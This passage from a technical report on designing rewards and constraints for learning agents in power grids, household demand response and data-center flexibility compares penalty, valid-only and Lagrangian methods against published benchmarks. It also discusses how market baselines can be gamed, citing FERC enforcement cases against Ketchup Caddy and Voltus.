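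Neither form was better on both tasks. In the dispatch task, the tenfold penalty and the average offset left almost the same share of schedules invalid (0.126% and 0.097%), but the average offset gave clearly lower costs. In the voltage task, the tenfold penalty was better on both measures. This is probably because cost and safety conflict in the dispatch task but not in the voltage task. In random trials of the voltage task, cost and violations had a correlation of +0.78, so the agent could usually reduce both together. In the dispatch task the correlation was −0.42, meaning that cheaper schedules tended to violate the limits more.

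The design of the dispatch task makes that conflict likely. In the simulation, a connection to an outside grid covers any shortfall, and the objective counts only the cost of the local generators. An agent that ran none of them would have a cost of zero, and only the limit on imports makes that a bad schedule. The reward in the two-plant grid that omitted the requirement to meet demand had the same problem.

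In some cases, training data mattered more than the choice of reward. Agents trained on realistic sequences of demand and generation did far better than agents trained on uniformly random values. In the voltage task, the agents trained on random values almost never produced a valid schedule. The conventional solver found no solution for more than 99% of those random situations, so the agents had little chance to learn what a safe schedule looks like.

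### Letting a program search for the reward

A year later, *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2025) treated the two forms as the ends of a range set by ψ, the share of the cost that still counts when a schedule breaks a limit. The reward is the penalty form at ψ = 1 and the valid-only form at ψ = 0. Other settings control the weight of the penalties, the offsets, the training data and what the agent observes, for a total of 15 design choices.

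A search program proposed 100 designs for each of five grid tasks, trained three agents on each design, and used the results to choose the next ones. The hand-written design from 2024 never beat the best designs from the search, and in the dispatch task it was clearly worse with each of its five penalty weights. In a load-shedding task, the hand-written design consistently failed to stay within the limits. The best agents from the search found valid schedules in 7% more cases than the conventional solver.

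Wolgast and Nieße attribute the improvement in load shedding mainly to training data. Random situations alone had done badly in 2024, but mixing them with a limited set of realistic ones helped the agents respect the limits, probably because ordinary days contain few emergencies to learn from.

Subtracting the cost of the starting schedule from the cost of the agent's schedule also helped across the five tasks. In the two-plant grid, if the starting schedule costs $3,600, the cheapest safe schedule would score +400 instead of −3,200. The ranking of schedules within each situation stays the same, but the reward now mostly reflects what the agent can change.

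The designs did not transfer fully to another learning algorithm. When Wolgast and Nieße replaced DDPG with SAC, a newer algorithm, the dispatch agent met the limits almost perfectly but had the highest costs of the four combinations tested. A team that changes its learning algorithm therefore has to test its reward again, even if the formula hasn't changed.

An automatic search also needs its own objective. The search program scored designs by their average excess cost and by the share of schedules that broke any limit. The second measure counts a line 0.1% over its rating the same as one 50% over. Someone still has to decide how bad each violation is, because the search will optimize whatever measure they choose.

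### Setting a budget for violations

Instead of guessing the right penalty, a designer can state how much violation is acceptable and let the training process find the penalty. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes the possible states of the grid, the actions available, the probability of each next state and the reward. The constrained version adds a separate cost signal for each kind of violation and a budget b for its total:

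maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b.

Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) its expected total violation. Lagrangian training combines them into one quantity,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − b),

where λ is a penalty that changes during training:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record rewards and violations separately.
2. Adjust the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the violations.
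3. Raise λ if the violations exceeded the budget. If they were below it, lower λ, but never below zero.
4. Repeat until both the policy and λ settle.

Suppose the two-plant grid has a budget of 1 MW of average overload, and the agent always finds the best schedule for the current λ. λ starts at $1, rises by $2 for every megawatt over budget, and falls by $2 for every megawatt under it. In the first round, the agent overloads the line by 10 MW, which is 9 MW over budget, so λ rises by $18 to $19. Over the next two rounds λ rises to $37 and then to $55, where overloading no longer pays. The agent stops overloading the line, which puts it 1 MW under budget, so λ falls by $2 a round. When λ reaches $39, the agent overloads the line again and λ jumps to $57.

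From then on, the agent repeats a cycle of nine safe rounds and one round with a 10 MW overload. The average overload is exactly 1 MW, so the agent meets its budget on average, but its policy never settles. Real algorithms change the policy gradually, which reduces the swings, but the problem still occurs in practice. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour object in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) that Lagrangian methods oscillate without extensive tuning and often produce unsafe actions along the way.

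A budget for average violations can also permit a severe one. If the budget for unserved demand is 1 MW on average, an agent can meet it by cutting off 1 MW every hour or 100 MW in one hour out of a hundred. Expected unserved energy is also an average, so it doesn't distinguish these cases either. A budget of zero prevents this in principle, because violations can't be negative and so average zero only if they never happen. But training covers only a limited number of situations, and λ can grow without bound if the agent can't find a policy with no violations.

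### What constrained agents have achieved

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated power-system tasks for comparing learning algorithms, provides the clearest recent test. In one task, an agent starts, stops and dispatches 54 generators on a 118-bus grid over a day, in half-hour steps, with British demand patterns. Pan and colleagues trained one group of agents on operating cost alone and another with Lagrangian penalties for line overloads and reserve shortfalls. They also tested both groups with every line's rating cut to 85% and with demand raised by 15%.

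| | Cost-only reward | Lagrangian training |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |
| Reserve shortfall rate | 7% | 0% |
| Line overload rate | 36% | 6% |
| Overload rate with lines cut to 85% | 49% | 16% |
| Overload rate with 15% more demand | 41% | 9% |

Lagrangian training removed the reserve shortfalls and most of the overloads, but it more than doubled the cost. The cost-only agents kept costs low partly by running the grid outside its limits. For comparison, a simple rule that starts plants in order of price until they cover demand plus a 5% reserve costs £2.89 million, although it ignores the line limits.

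Pan and colleagues define success in this task as no violation at any step, and the Lagrangian agents fail that test even under normal conditions. Their training set a budget for average violations, which is a weaker requirement. Designers who need a limit to hold at every step shouldn't expect that from a method that controls an average.

Constrained training can even make overloads more severe. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), built with grid operators, has 39 tasks in which an agent must keep a simulated grid running for a month in five-minute steps. On the smallest grid, with 14 buses, an ordinary learning algorithm, PPO, kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average by switching lines and connections. The Lagrangian version of PPO did poorly, and its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained agents. Marchesini and colleagues think the constraints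 made it too hard for the agent to learn to run the grid at all.

It is unclear which limits those agents faced, because the main text and appendix of *RL2Grid* disagree. The main text sets a budget of zero for load shedding and islanding (splitting the grid into islands), with a separate budget for overloads. The appendix gives zero for overloads and 50 for load shedding and islanding. A budget of 50 would never restrict anything, because the simulation ends at the first load shedding or islanding, and one step can add at most 2 to the amount counted against that budget. The appendix has probably swapped the two numbers, but anyone reusing the benchmark should check the code.

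A simple rule from grid operators helped much more than the constraints did. Under this rule, the agent does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. It raised PPO's survival on the 14-bus grid from 74% to 99%, and that of another algorithm, DQN, from 7% to 86%. On the larger grids in the main comparison, no agent survived more than 29% of the month on average, with or without such rules. These figures come from standard algorithms with 48 hours of computing time, so they are a baseline for researchers to beat and only weak evidence of the best that learning could do.

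Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a violation. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight constrained learning algorithms on industrial planning problems, including unit commitment with five generators and battery operation on a three-bus grid. Its unit-commitment task treats overloaded lines as a safety violation but includes load shedding in the reward as an operating cost. An agent could therefore cut off consumers without committing a safety violation. *RL2Grid* does count load shedding as a violation, so "safe" means different things in the two benchmarks.

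Ramanujam and colleagues consider an algorithm's performance reasonable if its reward is within 35% of the optimum and its violation score is below 25. At least one algorithm met this standard on each of the two power tasks. The most reliable algorithm overall, a Lagrangian method that limits how far the policy can move in each update, kept its violation score below 25 in five of eight test cases. This is useful progress for research, but a grid operator would want a much stricter safety standard.

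### Safe in training, unsafe in testing

An agent can learn to stay within a limit in training and still break it later. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, Tabas and Zhang (2021) trained an agent to steady the frequency of a nine-bus grid with three generators and three controllable sources, such as batteries. The generators' rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians, and the reward included a penalty for exceeding that limit. The agent broke the limit early in training and then learned to stay within it, but broke it again in testing under different disturbances.

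Tabas and Zhang tuned the penalty by hand and show one example on a small grid, so we can't tell from their result how often this happens. But the explanation is general. Training covers a limited number of disturbances, and a low average penalty over those doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle the next one well.

More recent results fit this pattern. Ramanujam and colleagues found that violation scores for a Lagrangian version of SAC differed by more than 30% between training and evaluation on both power tasks. They suggest that the algorithm learned partly from stored experience that no longer matched its current behaviour. In *PowerZooJax*, reducing the line ratings raised the Lagrangian agents' overload rate from 6% to 16%.

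Tabas and Zhang instead restricted the agent's actions. Before training, they calculated a region of grid states in which some action can always keep the grid within its limits, whatever the next disturbance. A formula then converts each output of the neural network into an action that keeps the grid in that region. The agent stayed within the limits in training and testing, and cost less to run than a conventional linear controller with the same guarantee. The guarantee depends on a linear model of the grid and on disturbances staying within the assumed range. These assumptions are much easier to inspect than a neural network's behaviour.

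### Combining several goals in one number

Most grid rewards have to combine more than cost and one limit. The reward in *RL2Grid* is a weighted sum:

R = α·(survival) + β·(spare line capacity) + η·(economic cost, as a negative number).

Marchesini and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and kept the ones that gave the best training results. For agents that change plant output, these were 0.1 for survival, 0.3 for line capacity and 0.6 for cost. The weights are reasonable for an experiment, but they aren't based on any estimate of what a blackout costs, so an operator shouldn't copy them as if they were.

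The discount factor is another weight, and it is easy to overlook. It makes rewards count less the further they lie in the future. Marchesini and colleagues settled on 0.9 per five-minute step, so a reward an hour away counts 0.9¹² = 28% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two hours away counts 8%, although the benchmark measures survival over a month. Steep discounting makes learning easier, but it gives the agent little incentive to keep a battery charged for the evening.

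Hussain and colleagues used a different combination. Their agents balance the three phases of a local distribution grid, the three parallel alternating currents that should carry equal loads. The reward is

r = ⅓·(e^(−k₁L₁) + e^(−k₂L₂) + e^(−k₃L₃)),

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ measure uneven loading, voltage errors and phase-angle errors, and the constants k set how sensitive each term is. Every term lies between 0 and 1, so one large error can't drown out the others. The designers also replaced the standard measure of voltage imbalance with phase angles, because the standard measure is so small in normal operation that agents concentrated on the voltage level instead.

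This reward has a drawback: it becomes almost flat when performance is poor. Raising k₁L₁ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the first term from 1 to 0.905, but raising it from 5 to 10, a far more serious deterioration, lowers the term by less than 0.007. An agent at 10 would therefore gain almost nothing by halving k₁L₁. A bounded reward needs separate protection against extremes, which Hussain and colleagues provide with a measure of voltage violations and a second policy that takes over when a classifier predicts a violation. They also train the agents to estimate the whole range of possible returns, because an average hides rare bad outcomes.

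Their paper describes the violation measure as zero when every voltage is within its limits, but the printed formula adds the absolute distances from the two limits. With limits of 0.95 and 1.05, a perfect voltage of 1.00 would score 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. No voltage would score zero, so an agent trained on that formula would never see an action labelled safe. This is most likely a misprint that never reached the code, but trying the formula on one normal voltage is enough to reveal it.

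### Few documented exploits

The agents in these experiments broke many limits, but none of the papers documents a grid, building or battery agent that found a clever loophole in its reward. The cost-only agents in *PowerZooJax* pursued the reward they were given, with predictable results. Wolgast and Nieße's 2025 paper comes closest. It warns that agents might exploit impossible actions, such as setting solar panels to full output at night, and recommends action ranges that rule them out.

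This is weak evidence that exploits are rare. The experiments measured only costs and violations of listed limits, so they would have missed a loophole that harmed something unlisted. Almost all of them also ran in simulators. State Grid's agent in Xinchang County controls real equipment, but its reward is unpublished, so outsiders can't check it for gaps. More capable learners may also find gaps that these agents missed.

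### Choosing a form

A designer should first decide what to leave out of the reward. If the designer can build a limit, such as a plant's maximum output, into the available actions, the agent never has to learn it. The designer should also ask whether the task needs a learning agent. If a solver can finish within the five minutes available, it will handle the listed limits more reliably than any agent described here.

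The penalty form is the best starting point for the limits that remain, and Wolgast and Nieße recommend it too. It gives the agent feedback on cost and safety after every action, and it suits limits that the grid can exceed slightly for a short time. The size of the penalty should reflect how often an overload is acceptable. On the two-plant line, a designer who will accept overloads 1% of the time needs a penalty of about $4,000 per megawatt, a hundred times the shadow price.

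The valid-only form is worth trying when cheap schedules tend to be unsafe and even a small violation is unacceptable. Given the results with the worst-case offset, an offset based on the average cost is a sensible first choice, and the designer can raise it if too many schedules are still invalid. Either form needs at least ten training runs, and the designer should report the worst run as well as the average.

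Lagrangian training suits limits that come with a natural budget, such as the number of hours a year that a transformer may run hot. Each kind of violation should have its own budget, and larger violations should use up more of it. Lagrangian training is a poor fit for limits that must never be broken. Those need a restriction on the agent's actions or a run-time check, whatever reward the agent was trained on.

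Before training, the designer should work out the reward by hand for a few schedules whose ranking is obvious. In the two-plant grid, these would be the cheapest safe schedule, the 10 MW overload, the wasteful safe schedule and both plants switched off. If switching off both plants scores best, as it does when a reward counts only fuel, the designer has found the mistake in minutes instead of after a million training steps.

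## Setting terms for agents that shift consumers' demand

While a dispatch agent works for the grid operator, an agent that runs a thermostat, car charger, home battery or data center works for a customer, often through an aggregator. Its objective has to include harms that electricity meters don't record, such as a hot bedroom or a car that isn't ready in the morning. The objective usually leaves out effects on the rest of the grid, although the cheapest schedule for one home can overload the local grid when every home on the street follows it.

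### A household's objective

For a home with air conditioning, a battery and an electric car, a typical objective is

minimize Σₜ (λₜ·gₜ − ρₜ·rₜ + w·dₜ + κ·bₜ) + M·P(miss).

In hour t, the home buys gₜ kilowatt-hours at price λₜ. It earns ρₜ for each of the rₜ kilowatt-hours by which it cuts its use below a baseline. The weight w converts discomfort dₜ into money. Each of the bₜ kilowatt-hours the battery delivers costs κ in wear. The last term is the chance of missing a deadline multiplied by the cost M of missing it.

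Some of these numbers are easy to calculate. A $6,000 battery that can deliver 60,000 kWh over its life loses $0.10 of value with each kWh it delivers, so κ is $0.10 per kWh and a price difference of $0.08 per kWh doesn't justify using the battery.

M is harder to choose. Suppose the car needs 28 kWh by 7 a.m. from a 7 kW charger, which takes four hours, and electricity is cheapest from 3 to 7 a.m. Starting at 2 a.m. leaves an hour to spare if charging is interrupted, but it adds $0.35 because 7 kWh moves into an hour that costs $0.05/kWh more. If starting at 3 a.m. has a 5% chance of missing the deadline and starting at 2 a.m. has none, the agent starts early only when 0.05 × M is more than $0.35, so M must be above $7. If M is $5, the agent starts at 3 a.m., which saves the household $0.35 a night but leaves the car short of charge on about 18 mornings a year.

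Payments don't guarantee full delivery either. *CityLearn v3* (2026), a simulation framework for communities that share renewable energy, includes a test with three requests to change consumption by a total of 190 kWh. Compared with ordinary operation, software that took the payments and shortfall penalties into account lowered the net cost by €73 and cut the shortfall from 101.1 to 51.6 kWh, which was still 27% of the requested change.

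### How a small discomfort weight overheats a home

Suppose a household prefers 24°C, and keeping the home one degree cooler takes another 0.2 kW. Let p be the price of electricity plus any payment for using less. Each degree of warmth then saves 0.2·p dollars an hour. If the objective charges w·(T − 24)² dollars an hour for discomfort at temperature T, the agent lets the home warm up until the two effects balance:

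2w·(T − 24) = 0.2·p, so T = 24 + 0.1·p/w.

The table gives the resulting indoor temperatures.

| Rule | Mild day: 28°C outside, p = $0.25/kWh | Hottest day: 40°C outside, p = $2/kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of $0.02 | 25.25°C | 34°C |
| Weight of $0.10 | 24.25°C | 26°C |
| Weight of $0.02 and a 27°C limit | 25.25°C | 27°C |

The $0.02 weight seems harmless on a mild day, but on the hottest day it lets the home reach 34°C, because the agent saves $4 an hour and counts the discomfort as only $2. Prices peak when everyone needs cooling, and the outdoor air is too hot to limit the indoor temperature as it would on a mild day. A designer who tests the agent only in spring will miss both problems.

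Raising the weight helps, but no single weight is safe at every price. At $5/kWh, the Texas wholesale ceiling, even the $0.10 weight gives 29°C. A temperature limit protects better against dangerous heat because it doesn't depend on the price, while the weight is useful for trading small amounts of comfort for money below the limit. Like most grid limits, the temperature limit should be soft with a very high penalty, because an undersized air conditioner may be unable to hold 27°C.

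A right to override lets a household account for a new baby or a fever that the agent doesn't know about, which neither a weight nor a limit can do. It works only if somebody is at home, awake and able to use it, so it is weak protection for some vulnerable households. If an override costs the agent a payment and nothing else in its objective measures discomfort, the agent can score well by choosing homes where nobody objects, however hot they get.

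Britain plans to require both kinds of protection. The UK Government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would let users of car chargers and electric heating override flexibility services. Appliances would also have to reject any signal that puts people's health or safety at risk, even if the user sent it.

### How often people override

In programs that control thermostats directly, up to 30% of households override the setting during an event, according to a 2017 report cited in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025). If 30% drop out, an aggregator that needs 10 MW from homes offering 2 kW each has to sign up 7,143 homes instead of 5,000.

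Even that margin may be too small on the worst day, because overrides depend on the weather. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) used Ecobee smart thermostat data to study a request to save energy during extreme cold. Its findings suggest that households tend to override their usual settings in such cold whether or not there is an emergency. An override rate measured on ordinary days therefore poorly predicts overrides on the days when the grid most needs the reduction.

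Drivers seem much more willing to leave charging to software, probably because they don't notice when a parked car charges as long as it is ready on time. Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues ran a field experiment on a British tariff that uses AI to schedule charging based on wholesale prices and the grid's needs. The trial covered more than 13,000 households for 12 months, according to EV Fleet World's *AI-managed EV charging could dramatically cut energy bills*. The tariff reduced household demand in peak hours by 42%, and Evison (2025), in *AI-managed EV charging ‘could save £650’ on bills*, reported that all car charging moved to off-peak hours. More than half the households never overrode the AI, and 85% of those that adopted the tariff kept it for the full year, according to GB News.

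This is strong evidence that the tariff shifts demand, because the researchers randomly assigned financial incentives to join. It applies most directly to households that an incentive can persuade to join. It provides little evidence about heating or cooling, where people feel the effect of a bad decision within an hour or two.

CrowdFlex, a British program led by the system operator NESO, has tested household flexibility on a larger scale. NESO reports that one trial, run by the supplier OVO, had more than 55,000 participants and 76 events between October 2024 and March 2025. Another trial tested whether paying drivers to plug in more often gives companies more charging to control while still meeting each driver's charge level and ready-by time.

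The charger company Ohme took part in more than 400 events, with up to 20,000 customers in a trial and almost 150 MW of flexibility at the peak, according to Transport + Energy (2026). That is about 7.5 kW per customer, roughly the full rating of a home charger. All 20,000 cars are unlikely to have been charging at once, so the figure may describe the capacity under control rather than a measured change in demand.

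### Objectives that stop too early

An objective that covers a fixed period gives no value to energy still stored when the period ends. Suppose a home battery holds 10 kWh at 11 p.m., when electricity sells for $0.20/kWh, and the price will be $0.50/kWh at 7 a.m. After $0.10/kWh of battery wear, selling now earns $0.10/kWh, or $1, while waiting would earn $0.40/kWh, or $4. If the objective stops at midnight, the agent sells everything, and the household earns $3 less than it would by waiting and starts the morning with an empty battery.

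The usual remedy is to add the value of the stored energy to the objective:

minimize (cost up to midnight) − v·S,

where S is the energy in the battery at midnight and v is what a stored kilowatt-hour is expected to earn later. Here v is $0.40, so the agent sells tonight only if the price is above $0.50. The value must not be too high, however. At a v of $0.60 the agent would wait for a price above $0.70, and the battery would stay full through the morning peak. The first few kilowatt-hours are also worth more than the last, because they cover the most expensive hours, so a careful designer makes v fall as the battery fills.

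Two other remedies avoid estimating v. The designer can require the battery to end each day at least as full as it started, which is simple but misses opportunities when tomorrow looks different from today. Or the agent can plan 48 hours ahead, carry out only the first hour and then plan again. Each plan still empties the battery by hour 48, but the agent never carries out that part.

In *Learning a Local Trading Strategy*, Ju and Crozier (2024) trained agents for a 400 MWh battery next to a solar plant, using an objective that adds up trading profit over a fixed period and ignores the energy left at the end. In a week-long simulation, this omission matters only once, but if the same objective restarted every midnight, the error would recur every day. Discounting future profit steeply has a similar effect, even without a fixed end point.

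### Rebound after an event

Buildings store cold much as batteries store electricity, so a thermostat agent can make the same mistake. If its objective covers only an event from 5 to 7 p.m., leaving the home hot at 7 p.m. adds almost no penalty. The air conditioner then has to work harder than usual to cool the home again, which engineers call rebound.

On the 40°C day in the example, keeping a home at 24°C takes 3.2 kW. Suppose an aggregator cuts this to 1.2 kW in each of 5,000 homes, a total reduction of 10 MW. When the event ends, every air conditioner runs at its maximum of 5 kW, and demand goes from 10 MW below normal to 9 MW above it. If the grid is still short of power at 7 p.m., the event has only postponed the problem.

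A household's agent has no reason to prevent this, because one home's rebound doesn't change the price it pays. The buyer of the flexibility therefore has to set terms for the recovery period, by charging for the rebound, limiting it or having homes return in groups. Two Arizona utilities set such terms in a data-center trial, requiring power use to return gradually over 15 minutes and stay below its level before the event (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025, *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*).

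### When many devices follow the same price

Moving all car charging to off-peak hours stops working well once enough cars do it. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW start when a cheap rate begins at midnight, demand jumps by 700 MW within seconds. Each agent has chosen the best time for its own household, because the price it was given doesn't rise as the others switch on.

In Britain, the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* address the jump by requiring home and workplace chargers, by default, to delay each start or change of charging rate by a random time of up to 600 seconds. Chargers must also be able to apply delays of up to 1,800 seconds. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while the charger is providing a response service to the grid, because a delay would defeat the purpose of that service.

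With delays spread evenly over ten minutes, the load rises by 70 MW a minute, which gives power plants time to respond. Over 30 minutes, it would rise by 23 MW a minute. A random delay slows the rise, but the load still reaches 700 MW. If each car needs 28 kWh by 7 a.m., spreading the charging evenly over the seven hours would need only 400 MW. That requires either an aggregator that schedules the cars together or prices that differ between groups of homes.

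The UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) proposed updating the rule to extend random delays to electric heating and home batteries, which could also switch on at the same time. Some companies had read the right to cancel a delay as permission to switch delays off permanently, so the draft would also restore the delay the next time the device is used.

BEAMA, the heating manufacturers' trade body, objects in its *SSES ESA Consultation Response Covering Letter* that heating appliances run almost all the time and would constantly be at risk of a delay, at the expense of comfort. The objection has some merit, because the draft rule applies whenever an appliance's power would change, and a modern heat pump adjusts its power often. A delay of up to ten minutes matters little when a heat pump starts up in a well-insulated home, so limiting the rule to large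 changes might satisfy both sides.

In August 2026 the government still planned to apply the appliance requirements from 31 December 2027, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026). Companies that control household devices as a service to the grid would need a licence from March 2028, subject to Parliament's approval.

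Learning agents might reduce the problem by behaving less alike. In Ju and Crozier's simulations, trained agents' actions varied more between locations than those set by a simple rule of buying below one price and selling above another. The simulations covered only three locations in California, and thousands of copies of one agent would still act together if they were receiving the same price.

### Limits for the local network

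A national price can be low while a street's transformer is overloaded. Suppose a 200 kW transformer serves 100 homes that each use 1 kW at night, and 30 of them also charge a car at 7 kW. The total is 100 + 210 = 310 kW, 55% more than the transformer can carry. To study this effect, Samende et al. (2025), in *Herding from uncoordinated smart charging of EVs*, recruited 96 British homes whose charging followed their suppliers' prices and was not coordinated with local network conditions.

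Australian network companies send each home a limit that changes with local conditions, called a dynamic operating envelope. It can restrict exports, to stop rooftop solar panels from pushing the voltage too high at midday, or imports, to prevent overloads at night. Export limits are better established. In South Australia, for example, SA Power Networks offers solar homes an export limit that varies between 1.5 and 10 kW instead of a low fixed one.

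Such a limit is a hard constraint set from outside, and the agent can pursue any objective within it. On the overloaded street, the transformer has 100 kW to spare, or 3.3 kW for each of the 30 cars. At that rate, a car that needs 28 kWh would take 8.4 hours to charge. If its agent waits for the cheap rate at midnight, the car will have received only 23 kWh by 7 a.m. The agent therefore needs a forecast of the limit, and the deadline term has to be large enough to make the agent start charging before 11 p.m. Splitting the capacity equally is also a choice about fairness, since some homes need more than others.

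### Data centers that rank their jobs

For data centers, the limit is on delay rather than room temperature, and customers can say how much they will tolerate. Emerald AI's software, which Colangelo and colleagues tested in Phoenix in May 2025, sorts computing jobs into four tiers by how far it may reduce their average speed over a period of three to six hours. The length of that period matters as much as the percentage reduction, as the table shows.

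| Tier | Allowed loss of average speed | Longest full pause if the period is 3 hours | Longest full pause if it is 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | None | None |
| Flex 1 | 10% | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Flex 2 | 25% | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Flex 3 | 50% | 90 minutes | 3 hours |

Suppose each tier uses a quarter of the power and a paused job uses none. Over a three-hour event, pauses could then cut the average load by 21% if the period is three hours, and by 42% if it is six. A contract that gives the percentage without the period leaves the promised reduction uncertain by a factor of two.

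The software's objective was to deliver the requested power reduction, with the jobs' limits as constraints. It could limit how much power each chip drew, pause jobs, or give jobs fewer chips. One version, called greedy, affected few jobs because it slowed the most flexible ones first. Another, called fair, spread the slowdown across jobs in proportion to how much each allowed. Greedy pausing disturbed the fewest jobs, while fair power limits kept the average speed highest, so the choice depends on whether customers mind a small slowdown more than a rare long one.

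On a cluster of 256 GPUs (the chips that run most AI work), the software cut power by 25% for three hours in both events the utilities specified. It met the power targets and job limits in all 33 experiments, which included 212 jobs. In a re-enactment of California's August 2020 power shortage, it also cut power by 15% and then by a further 10%.

A second trial, in London in December 2025, tested faster and longer responses. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran 96 newer GPUs drawing 130 kW for five days. The software didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish. Grid partners sent 22 dispatch events containing more than 200 power targets, some without warning, and the cluster met them all. In one emergency test, it cut power by about 30% in 40 seconds. In other tests, it sustained cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. The highest-priority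 jobs kept nearly their full speed.

National Grid, which sent some of the events, counts them differently, as more than 200 simulated events. It also invests in Emerald AI, where most of both papers' authors work. The measurements are still good evidence that the control method works, but they are weaker evidence of how much flexibility a typical data center can offer, because the teams chose the mix of jobs. The London cluster ran training and batch work, which can wait, and the Phoenix trial left real-time services alone.

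Production data suggest a much smaller amount, at least for immediate cuts. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, analysed 185 days of records from 155,410 GPUs at Alibaba. The records contain no power measurements, so Li estimated typical demand at 55.8 MW from how busy the chips were. Stopping all low-priority work would cut demand by 3.55 MW on average, or 6.35% of the total. The cut would be 5.99 MW if the idle chips also stopped drawing power, but a paused GPU normally stays on.

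The cut that a grid operator can rely on is smaller still, and it shrinks the longer the cut must last. In 95% of possible starting hours, the fleet could have held a cut of at least 2.51 MW for one hour, 2.32 MW for four hours or 1.95 MW for a whole day, assuming the software could stop every eligible job. A planner who assumed a fixed percentage based on the average would overstate the one-hour figure by 17% and the 24-hour figure by 47%. Combining clusters helps, but less than it would if their workloads varied independently.

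Li's 6% and the trials' 25% measure different things. Li counted only low-priority jobs that an operator could stop at once, whereas the trials also slowed more important jobs within agreed limits. High-priority training and batch work used another third of the fleet's computing power, and some of it could probably run more slowly. How much depends on what customers accept, which can't be determined from scheduler records.

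The difference has started to matter commercially. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) lists long-term supply contracts that already include cuts to machine-learning work, and a pilot that lets Silicon Valley Power monitor data-center load live and send it instructions. A fleet like Alibaba's that promised "25% flexibility" would have to cut 14 MW, about four times what it could cut on average by stopping its low-priority work. Li recommends that contracts instead state which power counts, how long the cut must last, how reliably it must be available and how the load may recover afterwards.

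## Keeping profit-seeking agents from exploiting market rules

A contract can specify how much a data center must cut its power use, for how long and how reliably, without specifying how to measure the cut. Market rules settle such questions with formulas, and an agent told to maximize revenue will optimize for those formulas. If a formula pays for something that doesn't help the grid, the agent's best strategy is to do it anyway. This is another case of reward misspecification, but here a market operator wrote the reward and many companies are optimizing against it.

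### Inflating a baseline

A meter can't measure how much electricity a home would have used without a request to cut back, so demand-response programs pay for the difference between an estimated baseline and the home's metered use. Suppose the baseline is the home's average use in the same hour of the last ten ordinary days, and the program pays $1 for each kilowatt-hour below it.

If the home uses 1 kWh more in that hour on each of the ten days, it pays an extra $2 at $0.20/kWh. Its baseline rises by 1 kWh, so three events soon afterwards bring in an extra $3. The household gains $1, and the program pays $3 for no extra reduction. In general, padding the baseline pays when

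k·r > N·p,

where k is the number of events, r the payment per kilowatt-hour, N the number of days in the average and p the price of electricity. Here the home needs more than two events.

A battery makes padding the baseline cheaper because it can charge with 1 kWh in the baseline hour and then supply the home in the next hour. If the battery loses a tenth of the energy and each kWh it delivers causes $0.10 of wear, padding costs $0.11 a day, or $1.10 over the ten days, and two events are enough to make a profit.

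An agent that plans several weeks ahead, or learns from its total reward over a season, can find this strategy, but one that plans a day at a time won't because it treats the baseline as fixed. Lengthening the horizon stops an agent from emptying the battery every midnight, but it also lets the agent control the baseline.

A program can overpay for demand reductions even when nobody inflates the baselines. Suppose 1,000 homes do nothing in response to an event, and half happen to use 1 kWh less than their baseline while the other half use 1 kWh more. A program that pays $1 per kWh for decreases and ignores increases pays $500 even though no home responded. Charging the same rate for increases brings the total to zero, unless the aggregator's agent can choose which homes take part. The agent would then pick homes that it expects to be empty that day, because they would probably use less than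 their baseline anyway.

### Selling reductions that nobody checked

Enforcement cases show which gaps in market rules people have exploited for profit. People devised the schemes in the cases below, so these cases are not evidence that an AI agent has found a loophole by itself.

Ketchup Caddy, a company set up to sell a car accessory, exploited a gap in the rules of MISO, the central US grid operator. MISO pays large consumers, or aggregators acting for them, to be ready to cut their power use in an emergency. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, found in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) that the company had enrolled customers without their knowledge. One co-owner, a programmer, spent about a year building a tool that copied customers' data from a utility's website. He used the data to find hours when a customer's use happened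 to drop, and the company submitted graphs of those drops as "mock tests", which MISO's rules accepted in place of a real reduction.

The company sold 211.1 MW in the 2019 auction, 303.2 MW in 2020 and 372.3 MW in 2021. The other co-owner, who devised the scheme, admitted knowing that the customers would not respond if MISO called on them. An anonymous tip exposed the scheme. It is unclear from the order whether MISO ever called on the customers. A real test would have been much harder to pass than a mock one.

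Ketchup Caddy received about $1 million, but its fictitious capacity did far more harm to other suppliers by lowering the auction price for everybody. MISO's market monitor reran the auctions without the false offers, and FERC's staff used the results to estimate the harm at $17.6 million. FERC ordered penalties of $25 million for the company and $1.5 million for the scheme's author, who also had to repay his half of the proceeds.

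The aggregator Voltus had real customers but sold more than they had agreed to provide. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025), it sold capacity in the 2017 auction from ten customers who had signed no contract, about 8% of its 226.9 MW total. It also registered some contracted customers for larger cuts than they had accepted. Voltus planned to find replacements after the auction. A MISO employee had confirmed that registration required no proof of a contract.

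A contractor who handled the registrations saw no explicit rule against using a few replacements, but thought the plan broke the "spirit" of the rules and said he raised his concerns with the chief executive. Voltus later agreed to repay $7.1 million and pay a $10.9 million penalty, and the former chief executive agreed to pay $1 million. Both accepted the facts without admitting or denying the violations.

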